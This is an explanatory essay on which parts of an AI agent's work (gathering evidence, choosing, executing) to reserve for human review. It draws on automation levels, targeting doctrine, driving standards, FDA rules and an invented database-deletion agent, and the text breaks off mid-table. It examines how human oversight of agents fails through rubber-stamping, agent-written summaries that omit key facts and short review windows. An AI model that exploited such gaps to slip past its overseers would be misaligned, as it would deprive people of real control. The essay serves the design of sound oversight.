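# Which functions of an AI agent should be reserved for humans

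## What it means to reserve a function for a human

An AI agent is a software system that gathers information, chooses an action and carries it out, often repeating these steps many times to finish a task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain computer systems. The rules for using an agent often keep part of the job for a person, who may have to read the evidence, choose the action or give final approval. A *reserved function* is a part of an agent's work that the rules require a human to do or authorise.

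People reserve functions for humans for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives both in its 2003 design standard for automation, which requires automated systems to leave the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. An authorized person's signature establishes responsibility, but it protects against failure only if that person would have refused to sign for a bad action. A company can therefore have human approval without protection from harm.

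### One cycle of an agent's work

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, focuses on getting a result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, focuses on who directs the work, describing systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from an older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who call an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The paper then defines an agent as a compound software system, with at least one AI model inside it, that operates in an environment and takes actions there.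 This definition is broad, but it includes the two parts that matter for dividing work with a human: input from the environment and actions that change it.

A cycle runs between the two. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives a programming example in which someone asks Claude to add a "like" button to a website. Claude reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, repeating the cycle if the tests fail. Anthropic's developer documentation page *agent loop* describes the same cycle in more mechanical terms. The model evaluates the request, calls tools (software for searching, reading files or issuing commands), receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete.

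An invented example shows how a cycle can go wrong. A company has an agent that deletes unused databases to save on storage costs. The agent reads the access logs, which record who or what opened each database and when, and judges which databases are unused. It then chooses whether to delete each unused database or archive it, which means moving it to cheaper storage where it can still be recovered. Then it acts, checks that the action worked and moves on.

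One of the databases holds records that the finance team opens once a year, to prepare the annual accounts. The logs cover only the last few months, so the agent finds no entry for the database, judges it unused, chooses to delete it and does so. The check at the end of the cycle finds no problem, because it tests whether the database is gone and whether any running program has failed, but not whether the database was unused.

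### Four functions, each at its own level

The standard way to take such a cycle apart comes from research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguish four:

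- *Information acquisition* is gathering the data. The database agent pulls the access logs.
- *Information analysis* is working out what the data show. The agent concludes that nobody uses the finance database.
- *Decision and action selection* is picking what to do. The agent picks deletion over archiving.
- *Action implementation* is doing it. The agent issues the command.

Here, *perception* means the first two functions together, *choice* means action selection, and *execution* means implementation. Other fields divide the same work using their own terms, such as the military "kill chain" and the numbered levels of driving automation.

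Acquisition and analysis belong together because a person who leaves both to the machine depends on it for the facts, but they can fail separately. The FAA standard gives the example of software that predicts conflicts between aircraft from radar data. A wrong prediction may come from faulty radar data or from the algorithm that combines the data, and the user needs to be able to tell which. In the database example, acquisition failed because the logs were too short, and analysis failed because the inference from "no recent access" to "unused" was too quick. Longer logs would have shown the yearly use, and a more cautious reading of the short logs would have left the question open.

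A function can also be partly automated. In the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, each of the four functions can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree. The company could let its agent read and interpret the logs without human help but allow it only to propose deletions. Or it could have an engineer list the unused databases by hand and leave the deleting to the agent.

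The best-known scale for these settings has ten levels and is older than the four functions. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how an operator and a computer could share control of remote underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. The table applies the FAA standard's version of the scale to the database agent.

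| Level | What the agent does about a database |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; an engineer does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options: keep, archive, delete |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option and leaves the rest to the engineer |
| 5 | Deletes the database if the engineer approves |
| 6 | Announces the deletion, waits a set time, and deletes unless the engineer objects |
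| 7 | Deletes the database, then tells the engineer |
| 8 | Deletes it, and tells the engineer only on request |
| 9 | Deletes it, and tells the engineer only if the agent judges that necessary |
| 10 | Deletes it without involving anyone |

The scale is still used for AI agents. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) maps its own five levels of autonomy to ranges on the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, traces the tradition behind today's autonomy levels back to it. The FAA standard also uses the scale to set a limit for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, where automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred course (level 4).

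On its own, though, the scale mostly describes choice and execution, and hardly covers perception. Levels 2 to 4 divide the choice between human and agent, levels 5 and 6 set who authorises the act, and levels 7 and above differ only in what the human is told afterwards. An engineer at level 4 seems to have a good deal of control, yet the agent may have gathered and interpreted every fact behind its recommendation. Giving each function its own level makes the agent's part in perception visible. For the same reason, the *degree of automation*, meaning how much of a task a machine does, has to count both how many functions the machine performs and how fully it performs each.

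Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action and can let a much weaker one run unattended on a simple task. So a company that reserves a function for a human is deciding how to use its agent, and it can change that decision later without changing what the software is able to do.

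### Consent and veto

Levels 5 and 6 of the scale both let a human stop a deletion, but they differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Level 5 requires *consent*, so the machine acts only after a human says yes. Level 6 gives the human a *veto*, so the machine acts unless a human says no in time. Suppose the engineer who oversees the database agent is ill for a day. Under consent, the request sits in a queue and the finance records survive, even though nobody has noticed the mistake. Under a veto, the time runs out and the agent deletes them.

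A veto therefore works only if somebody notices the announcement, reaches a judgement and answers before the deadline. A month might be long enough for the finance team to hear about the planned deletion, but a window of a few seconds makes level 6 almost the same as level 7, because the engineer learns of the deletion roughly as it happens.

Requiring consent stops work until a human responds, and in some tasks the delay itself does harm. If an agent guarding a network detects an intruder using a stolen password, the intruder can carry on while the agent waits for approval. A veto may protect the company better in that case. Consent is better suited to deleting old databases, because waiting uses a little storage, while a mistaken deletion may lose the data.

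The same distinction clarifies two phrases that people often use loosely. A human is *in the loop* when the agent's cycle cannot pass some point until the human consents or does that part of the work. A human is *on the loop* when the cycle runs by itself while the human watches and can veto an action or stop the agent. Neither phrase specifies which function the human holds or what evidence the human has, so an engineer who studies years of logs before each deletion and one who clicks "yes" forty times in a morning are both in the loop.

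Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, and their two most autonomous levels show how little control each arrangement can leave that user. At the higher level, the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The switch stops everything, so an observer cannot save one database and let the rest of the clean-up continue. One level below, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. Someone or something has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard for an agent to do reliably.

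The database example shows this difficulty. Suppose the company's rule is that the agent must ask before it deletes any database still in use. The agent has already mistakenly judged the finance database unused, so it never asks, and the human who was supposed to make the decision has no chance to catch the mistake. A rule that required consent for every deletion would avoid this problem, because it would not depend on the agent's judgment of which databases are in use, but the engineer would receive many more requests.

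### What it would take to stop the deletion

If the company does put a human somewhere in the cycle, the function reserved for that person determines what they would have to do to save the finance records.

If information acquisition were reserved for a person, they would have to notice that the logs cover too short a period, then get older logs, check a calendar of yearly tasks, and talk to the finance team. Looking for what is missing from a set of records is a harder habit to keep up than checking what is in it.

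Reserving information analysis for a human means that a person draws a separate conclusion from the same few months of logs the agent read. An empty log could mean that a database is abandoned or that somebody opens it only every spring. A person who knows how the company works might therefore write "unknown" where the agent wrote "unused".

Choice is different because a human can save the data without discovering the mistake. An engineer who archives everything that isn't clearly worthless will archive the finance records too, and the finance team will spend a morning retrieving them next year. But an engineer who accepts as fact that the records are unused, and considers only the cost of storage, has a good reason to delete them.

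At execution, the person types or confirms the command. If that is all they do, they carry out the machine's error. To prevent the deletion, they would have to redo part of the perception at a point when one keystroke would finish the task.

An approver rarely starts from the raw logs, since agents are used largely to spare people that reading, and is more likely to get a summary written by the agent. For the finance database, the summary might list no reads or writes in the logged period, no running program connected to it, a monthly storage bill, and a recommendation to delete. Every item is true, and the engineer can read the summary carefully, find it consistent and approve in good faith. But it leaves out the one fact that would change the engineer's mind, that the database was accessed last year, because the agent never retrieved it.

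Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which users lose interest and approve without looking. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user poses similar risks to one that earns money on its own. Inattention is a real danger, but the engineer here was attentive and would approve again after reading the summary more carefully.

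The engineer lacks an *independent check*, one based on evidence that the agent under review did not select or summarise. The FAA standard does not fully require one, but it advises designers to give users a way to inspect the information that goes into an automated system, and it adds that the system's own checks may not be enough.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends having a second agent review code, because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased and isn't influenced by the first agent's reasoning. But a second reviewer, human or machine, who sees only the same few months of logs will probably reach the same conclusion. Phoning the finance team would be an independent check, because it doesn't rely on those logs.

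The company could reserve all four functions, but then the engineer would be doing the agent's job. If it reserves fewer, each one still takes up part of the same few hours of somebody's day. Approving a summary takes seconds but, in this case, doesn't catch the error. Finding older evidence could catch it, but the engineer would have to spend that time again for each database on the list. A standing preference for archiving takes almost no attention, but the company would pay to store a lot of useless data. If a human can attend closely to only a small part of what an agent does, where in the cycle is that attention most useful?

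## How targeting, driving, medicine and software agents divide the work

Armed forces, carmakers and medical regulators had to decide what humans should pay attention to long before companies had AI agents, and they reached different answers. A commander usually approves a strike on a target that sensors and analysts have already found. The driver of a partly automated car does almost the opposite, watching the road while the car steers. A doctor using advisory software is supposed to be able to check the reasoning behind its advice.

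### Targeting

US military doctrine has a six-step sequence for attacking targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is often called the *kill chain*. Forces detect something that may be a target (*find*), establish where and what it is (*fix*) and keep it in view (*track*). At the *target* step, a commander's staff check the strike against the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and seek approval. Forces then carry out the strike (*engage*) and judge whether it worked and whether to repeat it (*assess*).

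The first three steps are perception, the target step is choice, and engagement is execution. Assessment is perception again and may start another cycle. Officers drew up the sequence to organise work that people were already doing, so it doesn't assign any step to a human. Rules on the use of force do that, and they mostly protect human judgment at the target step.

That can leave the humans with very little information. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional attack through six stages that do not copy any state's formal scheme. Software scans satellite images and flags twelve sites in a month. At one of them, a phone enters an area under watch and sends a text, which the system intercepts and translates. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches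 the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just enough for it to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirm or reject the score. The analyst looks at some of the evidence and confirms it. Command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone.

Airwars wrote the story as a warning. It clearly shows an arrangement in which humans make every formal decision, while software produces nearly everything they base those decisions on. It is not evidence of how often real strikes happen this way.

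### Boyd's loop

The kill chain is usually drawn as a line. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described a decision cycle with many more connections between its steps, the *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act). Orienting means making sense of observations using experience, training, cultural habits and fresh analysis. Observing and orienting together are roughly perception, deciding is choice, and acting is execution.

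Boyd's own diagram of the four parts, from his 1996 briefing *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, has more paths than the simple circle shown in popular versions. Feedback runs from both decision and action to observation, so that a pilot sees the results of a manoeuvre and adjusts. Two other paths, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control", start from orientation. One leads back to observation, because what pilots already believe affects where they look. The other skips the decision and leads straight to action, because a trained pilot often responds to a familiar situation without weighing options.

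Boyd was describing people in conflict and assigned no part of the loop to a machine, but his two extra paths matter when choosing which functions to reserve for humans. A rule that places a human at "decide" doesn't affect actions that take the path around that step. Suppose a company requires consent before its agent deletes a database but treats emptying temporary folders as routine. If someone keeps records in a temporary folder, the agent will delete them without asking. Because of the path back to observation, whoever interprets the evidence also influences what evidence comes in next, so perception is hard to hand over as a separate job.

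### Driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers, defines the six levels usually used to describe driving automation. The levels describe how a human and an automated system divide the *dynamic driving task*, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling in traffic. The task excludes deciding where and when to travel, so the levels don't cover who makes those decisions.

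Three terms explain most of the differences between the levels. *Object and event detection and response* means noticing and classifying what is on the road, preparing a response and carrying it out. *Fallback* means that somebody or something takes over the driving or brings the car to a stable stop when the system fails or reaches its limits. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

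| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when needed | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

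At Level 2, the car does most of the physical driving, but the driver has to watch both the road and the system because the system detects only some objects and events. The driver must step in at once when something goes wrong. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. Holding the button is a form of continuous consent, and it works because the driver can see what is in the car's path.

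At Level 3 the human may stop watching but must be ready for a *takeover*, which means resuming a task that the machine had been doing. SAE International calls this readiness *receptivity* and, to distinguish it from monitoring, compares it to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched it. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the human to intervene. Some failures come without a request. If a tyre bursts, for example, the human is expected to feel the car pull to one side and act.

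A Level 4 driving system does not need a human to take over when something goes wrong, and it also takes away some of the human's power to interrupt. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the user asks, but a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has stopped the car safely.

A car's automation level describes the role that designers expect a person to play, regardless of what the person does. SAE International notes that someone who fails to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver. The level can therefore help assign responsibility by showing that a human was supposed to be monitoring, but it is not evidence that they were.

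The scheme may soon change, because the international version of the standard, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as due for revision. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the levels developed and the criticisms of them.

### Clinical software

In American medicine the division of work helps determine which software a regulator oversees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. To qualify, a piece of software must meet four criteria, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

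1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

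Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, so the FDA can apply device rules, which may include review before sale. The criteria therefore make human judgment a condition of lighter regulation, whereas a targeting rule may prohibit acting without it.

The first criterion limits the exemption to software that does not interpret raw signals itself. In the FDA's example, software that drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can be exempt, but it is a device if it also analyses the scan to produce those findings. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern, which exempt software may not analyse. In terms of the four-function model, exempt software may do a good deal of information analysis, provided that a person or a regulated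 device has already turned the raw signal into a finding.

The FDA has recently relaxed its reading of the third criterion, which concerns choice. A doctor can choose from a ranked list of treatments but can only accept or reject a single recommendation. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can thus suggest a specific antibiotic without the FDA enforcing those requirements.

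That makes the fourth criterion more important. To satisfy it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software uses, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show what is missing or corrupted in the individual patient's record. The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, and says urgency makes this worse.

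The analyst in Airwars' story would fail this test. The system lists the evidence behind the man's score, but three minutes is too short to review it. The engineer approving the deletion of the finance database would do better under the FDA's approach, because a summary that identified its inputs and their gaps would show that the logs cover only a few months.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is weaker than an independent check. The FDA uses "independently" to mean that professionals apply their own judgment, but the software may still have selected the material they are judging. A doctor can often make up for this by examining the patient or asking a question that the software didn't cover.

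In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scheme that distinguishes medical software by how close its output is to an action. The FDA's guidance still refers readers to it for risk categories. Software can *inform* clinical management by setting out options or collecting relevant information, with no immediate action to follow. It can *drive* clinical management by guiding the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. Its output can also be used to *diagnose or treat*, meaning that somebody will act on it immediately or soon.

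The regulators combine these tiers with the seriousness of the patient's condition to get four categories of risk. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition falls in the highest, category IV. Software that only informs decisions about a critical condition falls in category II, alongside software that diagnoses a non-serious one. The tiers track how much of the choice remains with the clinician but are less informative about perception, because a program that only informs may still have picked out every fact the clinician reads.

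None of this covers people who check the work from outside. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a *task layer*, where people and software do the job, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene. In the paper's example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist who reviews its warnings and makes the diagnosis belongs to the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for changes in the software's performance. A hospital could let the first radiologist make every final decision and still have nobody in the oversight layer.

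### Roles for the users of software agents

Scales for AI agents tend to start from the user's role. Feng and colleagues define five such roles, of which approver and observer are the most hands-off. They apply all five to the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. They keep the model, its tools and its computer the same, so only the user's role changes.

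A user acting as an *operator* plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan and splits the work with the agent, perhaps giving it the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* advises while the agent leads. The agent asks which areas to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take direct control.

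When the user is an *approver*, the agent chooses its own sources and datasets, asks for a password or access key when it needs one, and asks the user to confirm the format of the final report. An *observer* receives the finished report.

The scale sorts agents by how and when they involve the user, not by whether they handle perception, choice or execution. In the example, the user's role in these functions shrinks sharply between consultant and approver. A consultant still has some say over which evidence the agent uses. The approver makes real decisions about bullet points and passwords, but these have little to do with whether the report's conclusions are right. The approver can specify beforehand which actions need permission, so a user who thought of it could include the choice of datasets.

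Companies have begun to use these roles to set controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts all five and pairs higher levels with stricter governance. Comparing such schemes requires care because the same role name can refer to the human or the AI. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the "consultant" is the human, and the agent runs the project. Lassiter and Bent also describe a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) where the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a human calls on it.

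### The schemes side by side

The table puts the schemes into common terms. Some entries are approximate, because the schemes don't all cut the work in the same places.

| Scheme | Perception | Choice | Execution | What the human keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | Find, fix, track, assess | Target | Engage | Usually, approval of the target |
| OODA loop | Observe, orient | Decide | Act | Not specified |
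| Driving, Level 2 | Driver, with limited detection by the system | Mostly driver | System steers and controls speed | Monitoring and immediate takeover |
| Driving, Level 3 | System | System | System | Takeover when needed |
| Exempt US clinical software | Software analyses findings, but not images or signals | Clinician, using recommendations | Clinician | Judgment, with a chance to review the basis |
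| International tier: inform | Software supplies information | Clinician | Clinician | Choice among options |
| International tier: drive | Software | Software guides the next step | Clinician | A narrower choice |
| International tier: diagnose or treat | Software | Software's output leads to prompt action | Clinician or device | Possibly very little choice |
| Agent with an approver | Agent | Agent, except for listed actions | Agent | Consent to listed actions, and help when the agent is stuck |

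In Level 2 driving, the machine takes over execution and the human keeps most of the perception, whereas in AI-assisted targeting the machine takes over much of the perception and the human keeps the choice. Software agents that need human approval resemble targeting more than driving, but they often take over execution as well.

Level 2 driving and remote targeting give a human very different chances of catching a mistake. A Level 2 driver can look through the windscreen and see a lorry that the car's sensors have missed. This gives the driver an independent check on the car, as long as they keep looking. A commander miles from the target depends on sensors, software and analysts for nearly every fact, and so may have full authority over the strike but no way to tell that the machine has misidentified somebody.

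The FDA's criteria address this gap more directly than a rule that only requires a human to decide, because they cover whether the person has the information and time to disagree with the software. That makes them the most useful model here for software agents, even though the FDA wrote them to determine which products it regulates. A company could apply the same two conditions to its engineer's approvals and find that some don't qualify as review.

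### Whether the functions can be separated

All of these comparisons assume that people can divide an agent's work into parts and assign them. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject this way of designing automation. The first half of their title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers have used to assign tasks since the 1950s. Dekker and Woods argue that such lists cannot work because automation changes what people do, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together.

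In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator, who is usually left responsible for abnormal conditions.

The database example illustrates the objection. Before the company had an agent, an engineer who wanted to clear out old databases would have read logs, asked other teams what they used and gradually learned that the finance team does its accounts in spring. When the company automates perception and reserves the choice for the same engineer, the engineer formally has the same function but loses the conversations that made the choice a good one, and a new engineer will never have had them.

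A second difficulty is that each step of an agent's perception contains its own small cycle of choice and action. When Feng and colleagues' agent researches the economics of AI for an approver, it decides which websites to search, skips articles it cannot open and picks datasets to analyse. All of this counts as perception because it gathers information. But each search is also a choice among possible searches, followed by an action whose result affects the next search.

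If a rule reserves every choice for the user of this agent, the user must approve each search and is effectively an operator. If it reserves only the final decision, the agent can shape that decision by selecting the evidence. A rule that just reserves "choice" doesn't specify which choices it covers, so a company has to pick some point between the two.

Researchers also disagree about where perception ends. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) divides corporate work into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional controls on the last two. In one of its examples, a painted car part arrives, an AI system tests it for visible defects, and the part is then sorted out or sent on. The paper counts the test as the decision. In the four-function model, judging whether the paint has a scratch would be information analysis, and the decision would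 be what to do with the part afterwards. A factory that reserved "the decision" for a human would therefore have a person inspect the paint under the paper's scheme, but under the four-function model that person would choose what to do with parts already marked as scratched.

Marx and colleagues address this problem by letting cycles contain other cycles. In their model, a decision can set off further decisions, and an observation made during execution can start a new round. The model fits the research agent well and keeps the stages distinct within each round, but a rule has to specify which round it applies to.

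Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the four functions, anticipated some of these complaints. In 2000 they acknowledged that their stages were a simplification, that real stages overlap and form cycles, and that automation changes human work rather than just replacing it. Their procedure for choosing a level of automation begins with its likely effects on the person, including workload, complacency and loss of skill. The model therefore does not require designers to assume that the human's remaining job stays the same, though it is easy to use that way.

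David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, has defended levels of automation on more practical grounds. Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied to his paper in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report two of his reasons: that the models are handy, and that researchers should be reluctant to discard the best thing they can offer designers until they have a replacement. Kaber admits that experiments on levels have given conflicting results, and he wants finer-grained models that might predict better.

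Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. They note that a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on levels of automation, but only four included anyone other than students. In those four and their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, they find little evidence that the level of automation predicts performance or workload in complex jobs. They also find no dependable pattern for *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next. Among the nuclear operators, it improved as automation increased. Five studies cannot settle the question, but these are the closest to the work that the models are supposed to guide.

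Experience in industry is mixed too. According to a 2013 report for the FAA that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines began with strict definitions of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in various combinations, which do not fit a single ranking from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber points to SAE International's adoption of levels for driving automation as a success. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that SAE's scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both act on the car's speed or steering.

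The critics argue persuasively that a single scale of levels poorly describes a system with many parts, and that knowing the level is not enough to predict how well people will perform. Their case against dividing up the functions to write a rule is weaker. An airline that doesn't use numbered levels still has to tell its pilots who is flying the aircraft, and a company still has to tell its engineer what an approval covers.

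If an agent decides where to look, such a rule has to name the choices reserved for humans, including any about which evidence to examine. The database company could let its agent read any logs, require it to list the sources it didn't open, and have the engineer choose one of those to open before approving a deletion. The engineer would then handle a small part of perception as well as the final choice, which might take a few minutes per database.

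## What a reserved function must do to prevent harm

Suppose the company adopts that rule, and its engineer opens one unread source before approving each deletion. This saves the finance records only if the source shows the mistake and the engineer recognises it, has the authority to stop the deletion, and does so before the data are permanently lost. Across the whole list, the engineer's wrong refusals must also do less harm than the right ones prevent.

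### Reaching and recognising the error

The engineer can receive a request without the information that would reveal the error, as with the agent's summary of the finance database. Gaube and colleagues call this a problem of *information availability* and note that the relevant signs may be hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

A person can also have the evidence and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect,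 and some had the evidence but misread it. Similarly, an engineer could find last spring's access to the finance database in the older logs and mistake it for a routine backup.

### Stopping it in time

Some reviewers recognise errors but can't act on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change someone's group, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff could reject a wrong debt notice. But their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff processed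 notices without proper review.

A person can also lose their power if they have too little time to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an override available for only a split second, so that the person may be unable to press the button.

The deadline for a human to step in depends on when the harm happens, which may be long after the agent acts. If an agent deletes a database by mistake but the company keeps a copy for a month, an engineer has a month to restore it. Other harms begin at once. If police arrest someone because a system has misidentified them, a human reviewer can get them released but can't undo the arrest.

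### When the human is wrong

A reviewer who can stop bad actions can also stop good ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Before answering, each participant saw the verdicts of a supposed lie-detecting AI, which the researchers had simulated. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 perfectly separates lies from truths, the more accurate of its two versions scored 0.90 alone, but only 0.76 after people had adjusted its verdicts. People were especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation of lying. Their adjustments made no significant difference to the score of the other version, which was barely better than guessing.

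Humans sometimes make better decisions than an algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either demands cash bail or releases the person on a signature. It found that replacing the judge with a risk-scoring algorithm would make the decisions less accurate, in particular because the algorithm would demand cash from more people who would not have reoffended if released.

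A reviewer that catches many errors can still do harm by rejecting correct work. In an experiment where AI models reviewed AI-generated answers, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own work caught the largest share of errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different family of models caught fewer errors but did improve accuracy. The model answering the questions ignored 83% of the self-reviewer's wrong rejections, which limited the damage. An agent that needs an engineer's consent can't ignore a refusal, so every wrong refusal takes effect.

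### Published conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective human oversight of a system. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help. They also need the *self-control* to concentrate and carry out a decision, and *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Causal power covers authority and timing, while epistemic access covers the evidence and the ability to read it. The other two conditions help explain why someone who meets the first two may still let an error through. A person watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be too bored to pay attention, and Robodebt's staff had reason to care more about their targets than about reducing the risk.

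In this account, a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An engineer who approves the finance deletion based on the agent's summary arguably isn't morally responsible for the loss, because the summary left out the fact they needed.

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They ask whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly, and whether the overseer has both the ability and a workable way to intervene. Neither framework makes the losses from wrong refusals a separate condition. Gaube and colleagues come closest with *synergy*, their most demanding form of oversight, in which people correct the AI's errors and leave its good work alone well enough that the two together do better than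 either would alone. A company that has already decided to use an agent can require only that the agent and the human together do better than the agent alone.

### A simple formula

A rough, home-made formula puts the conditions together:

**net benefit = N·e·r·d·s·H − N·(1−e)·r·f·C**

- *N* is the number of actions the agent proposes.
- *e* is the share of them that are errors.
- *r* is the share that a human reviews.
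- *d* is the chance that the reviewer detects an error.
- *s* is the chance that a detected error is stopped in time, which depends on authority as well as speed.
- *H* is the harm from an error.
- *f* is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks.
- *C* is the cost of each wrongly blocked action.

The first half is the harm prevented, and the second is the harm done by wrong refusals. Because the terms in the first half are multiplied, one very low value can make the result low even when the others are high. A reviewer who detects 80% of errors but can stop only a quarter of those in time prevents 20% of the harm.

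*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) is a precedent for this approach. It proposes a way to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The method compares how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and weighs the results by how serious each kind of error is and how common failures are.

Suppose the database agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 20 are wrong, and the company is considering three safeguards. An engineer could approve each deletion from the agent's summary, which takes 30 seconds and catches 10% of the errors. The engineer could instead search the full logs, including the older ones, to check each deletion independently, which takes five minutes and catches 80%. Or the company could skip approval and keep every deleted database for 30 days, during which people notice and reverse 90% of the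 errors. These numbers are invented.

| Safeguard | Review time | Errors prevented or undone | Errors left | Errors left if deletion is permanent |
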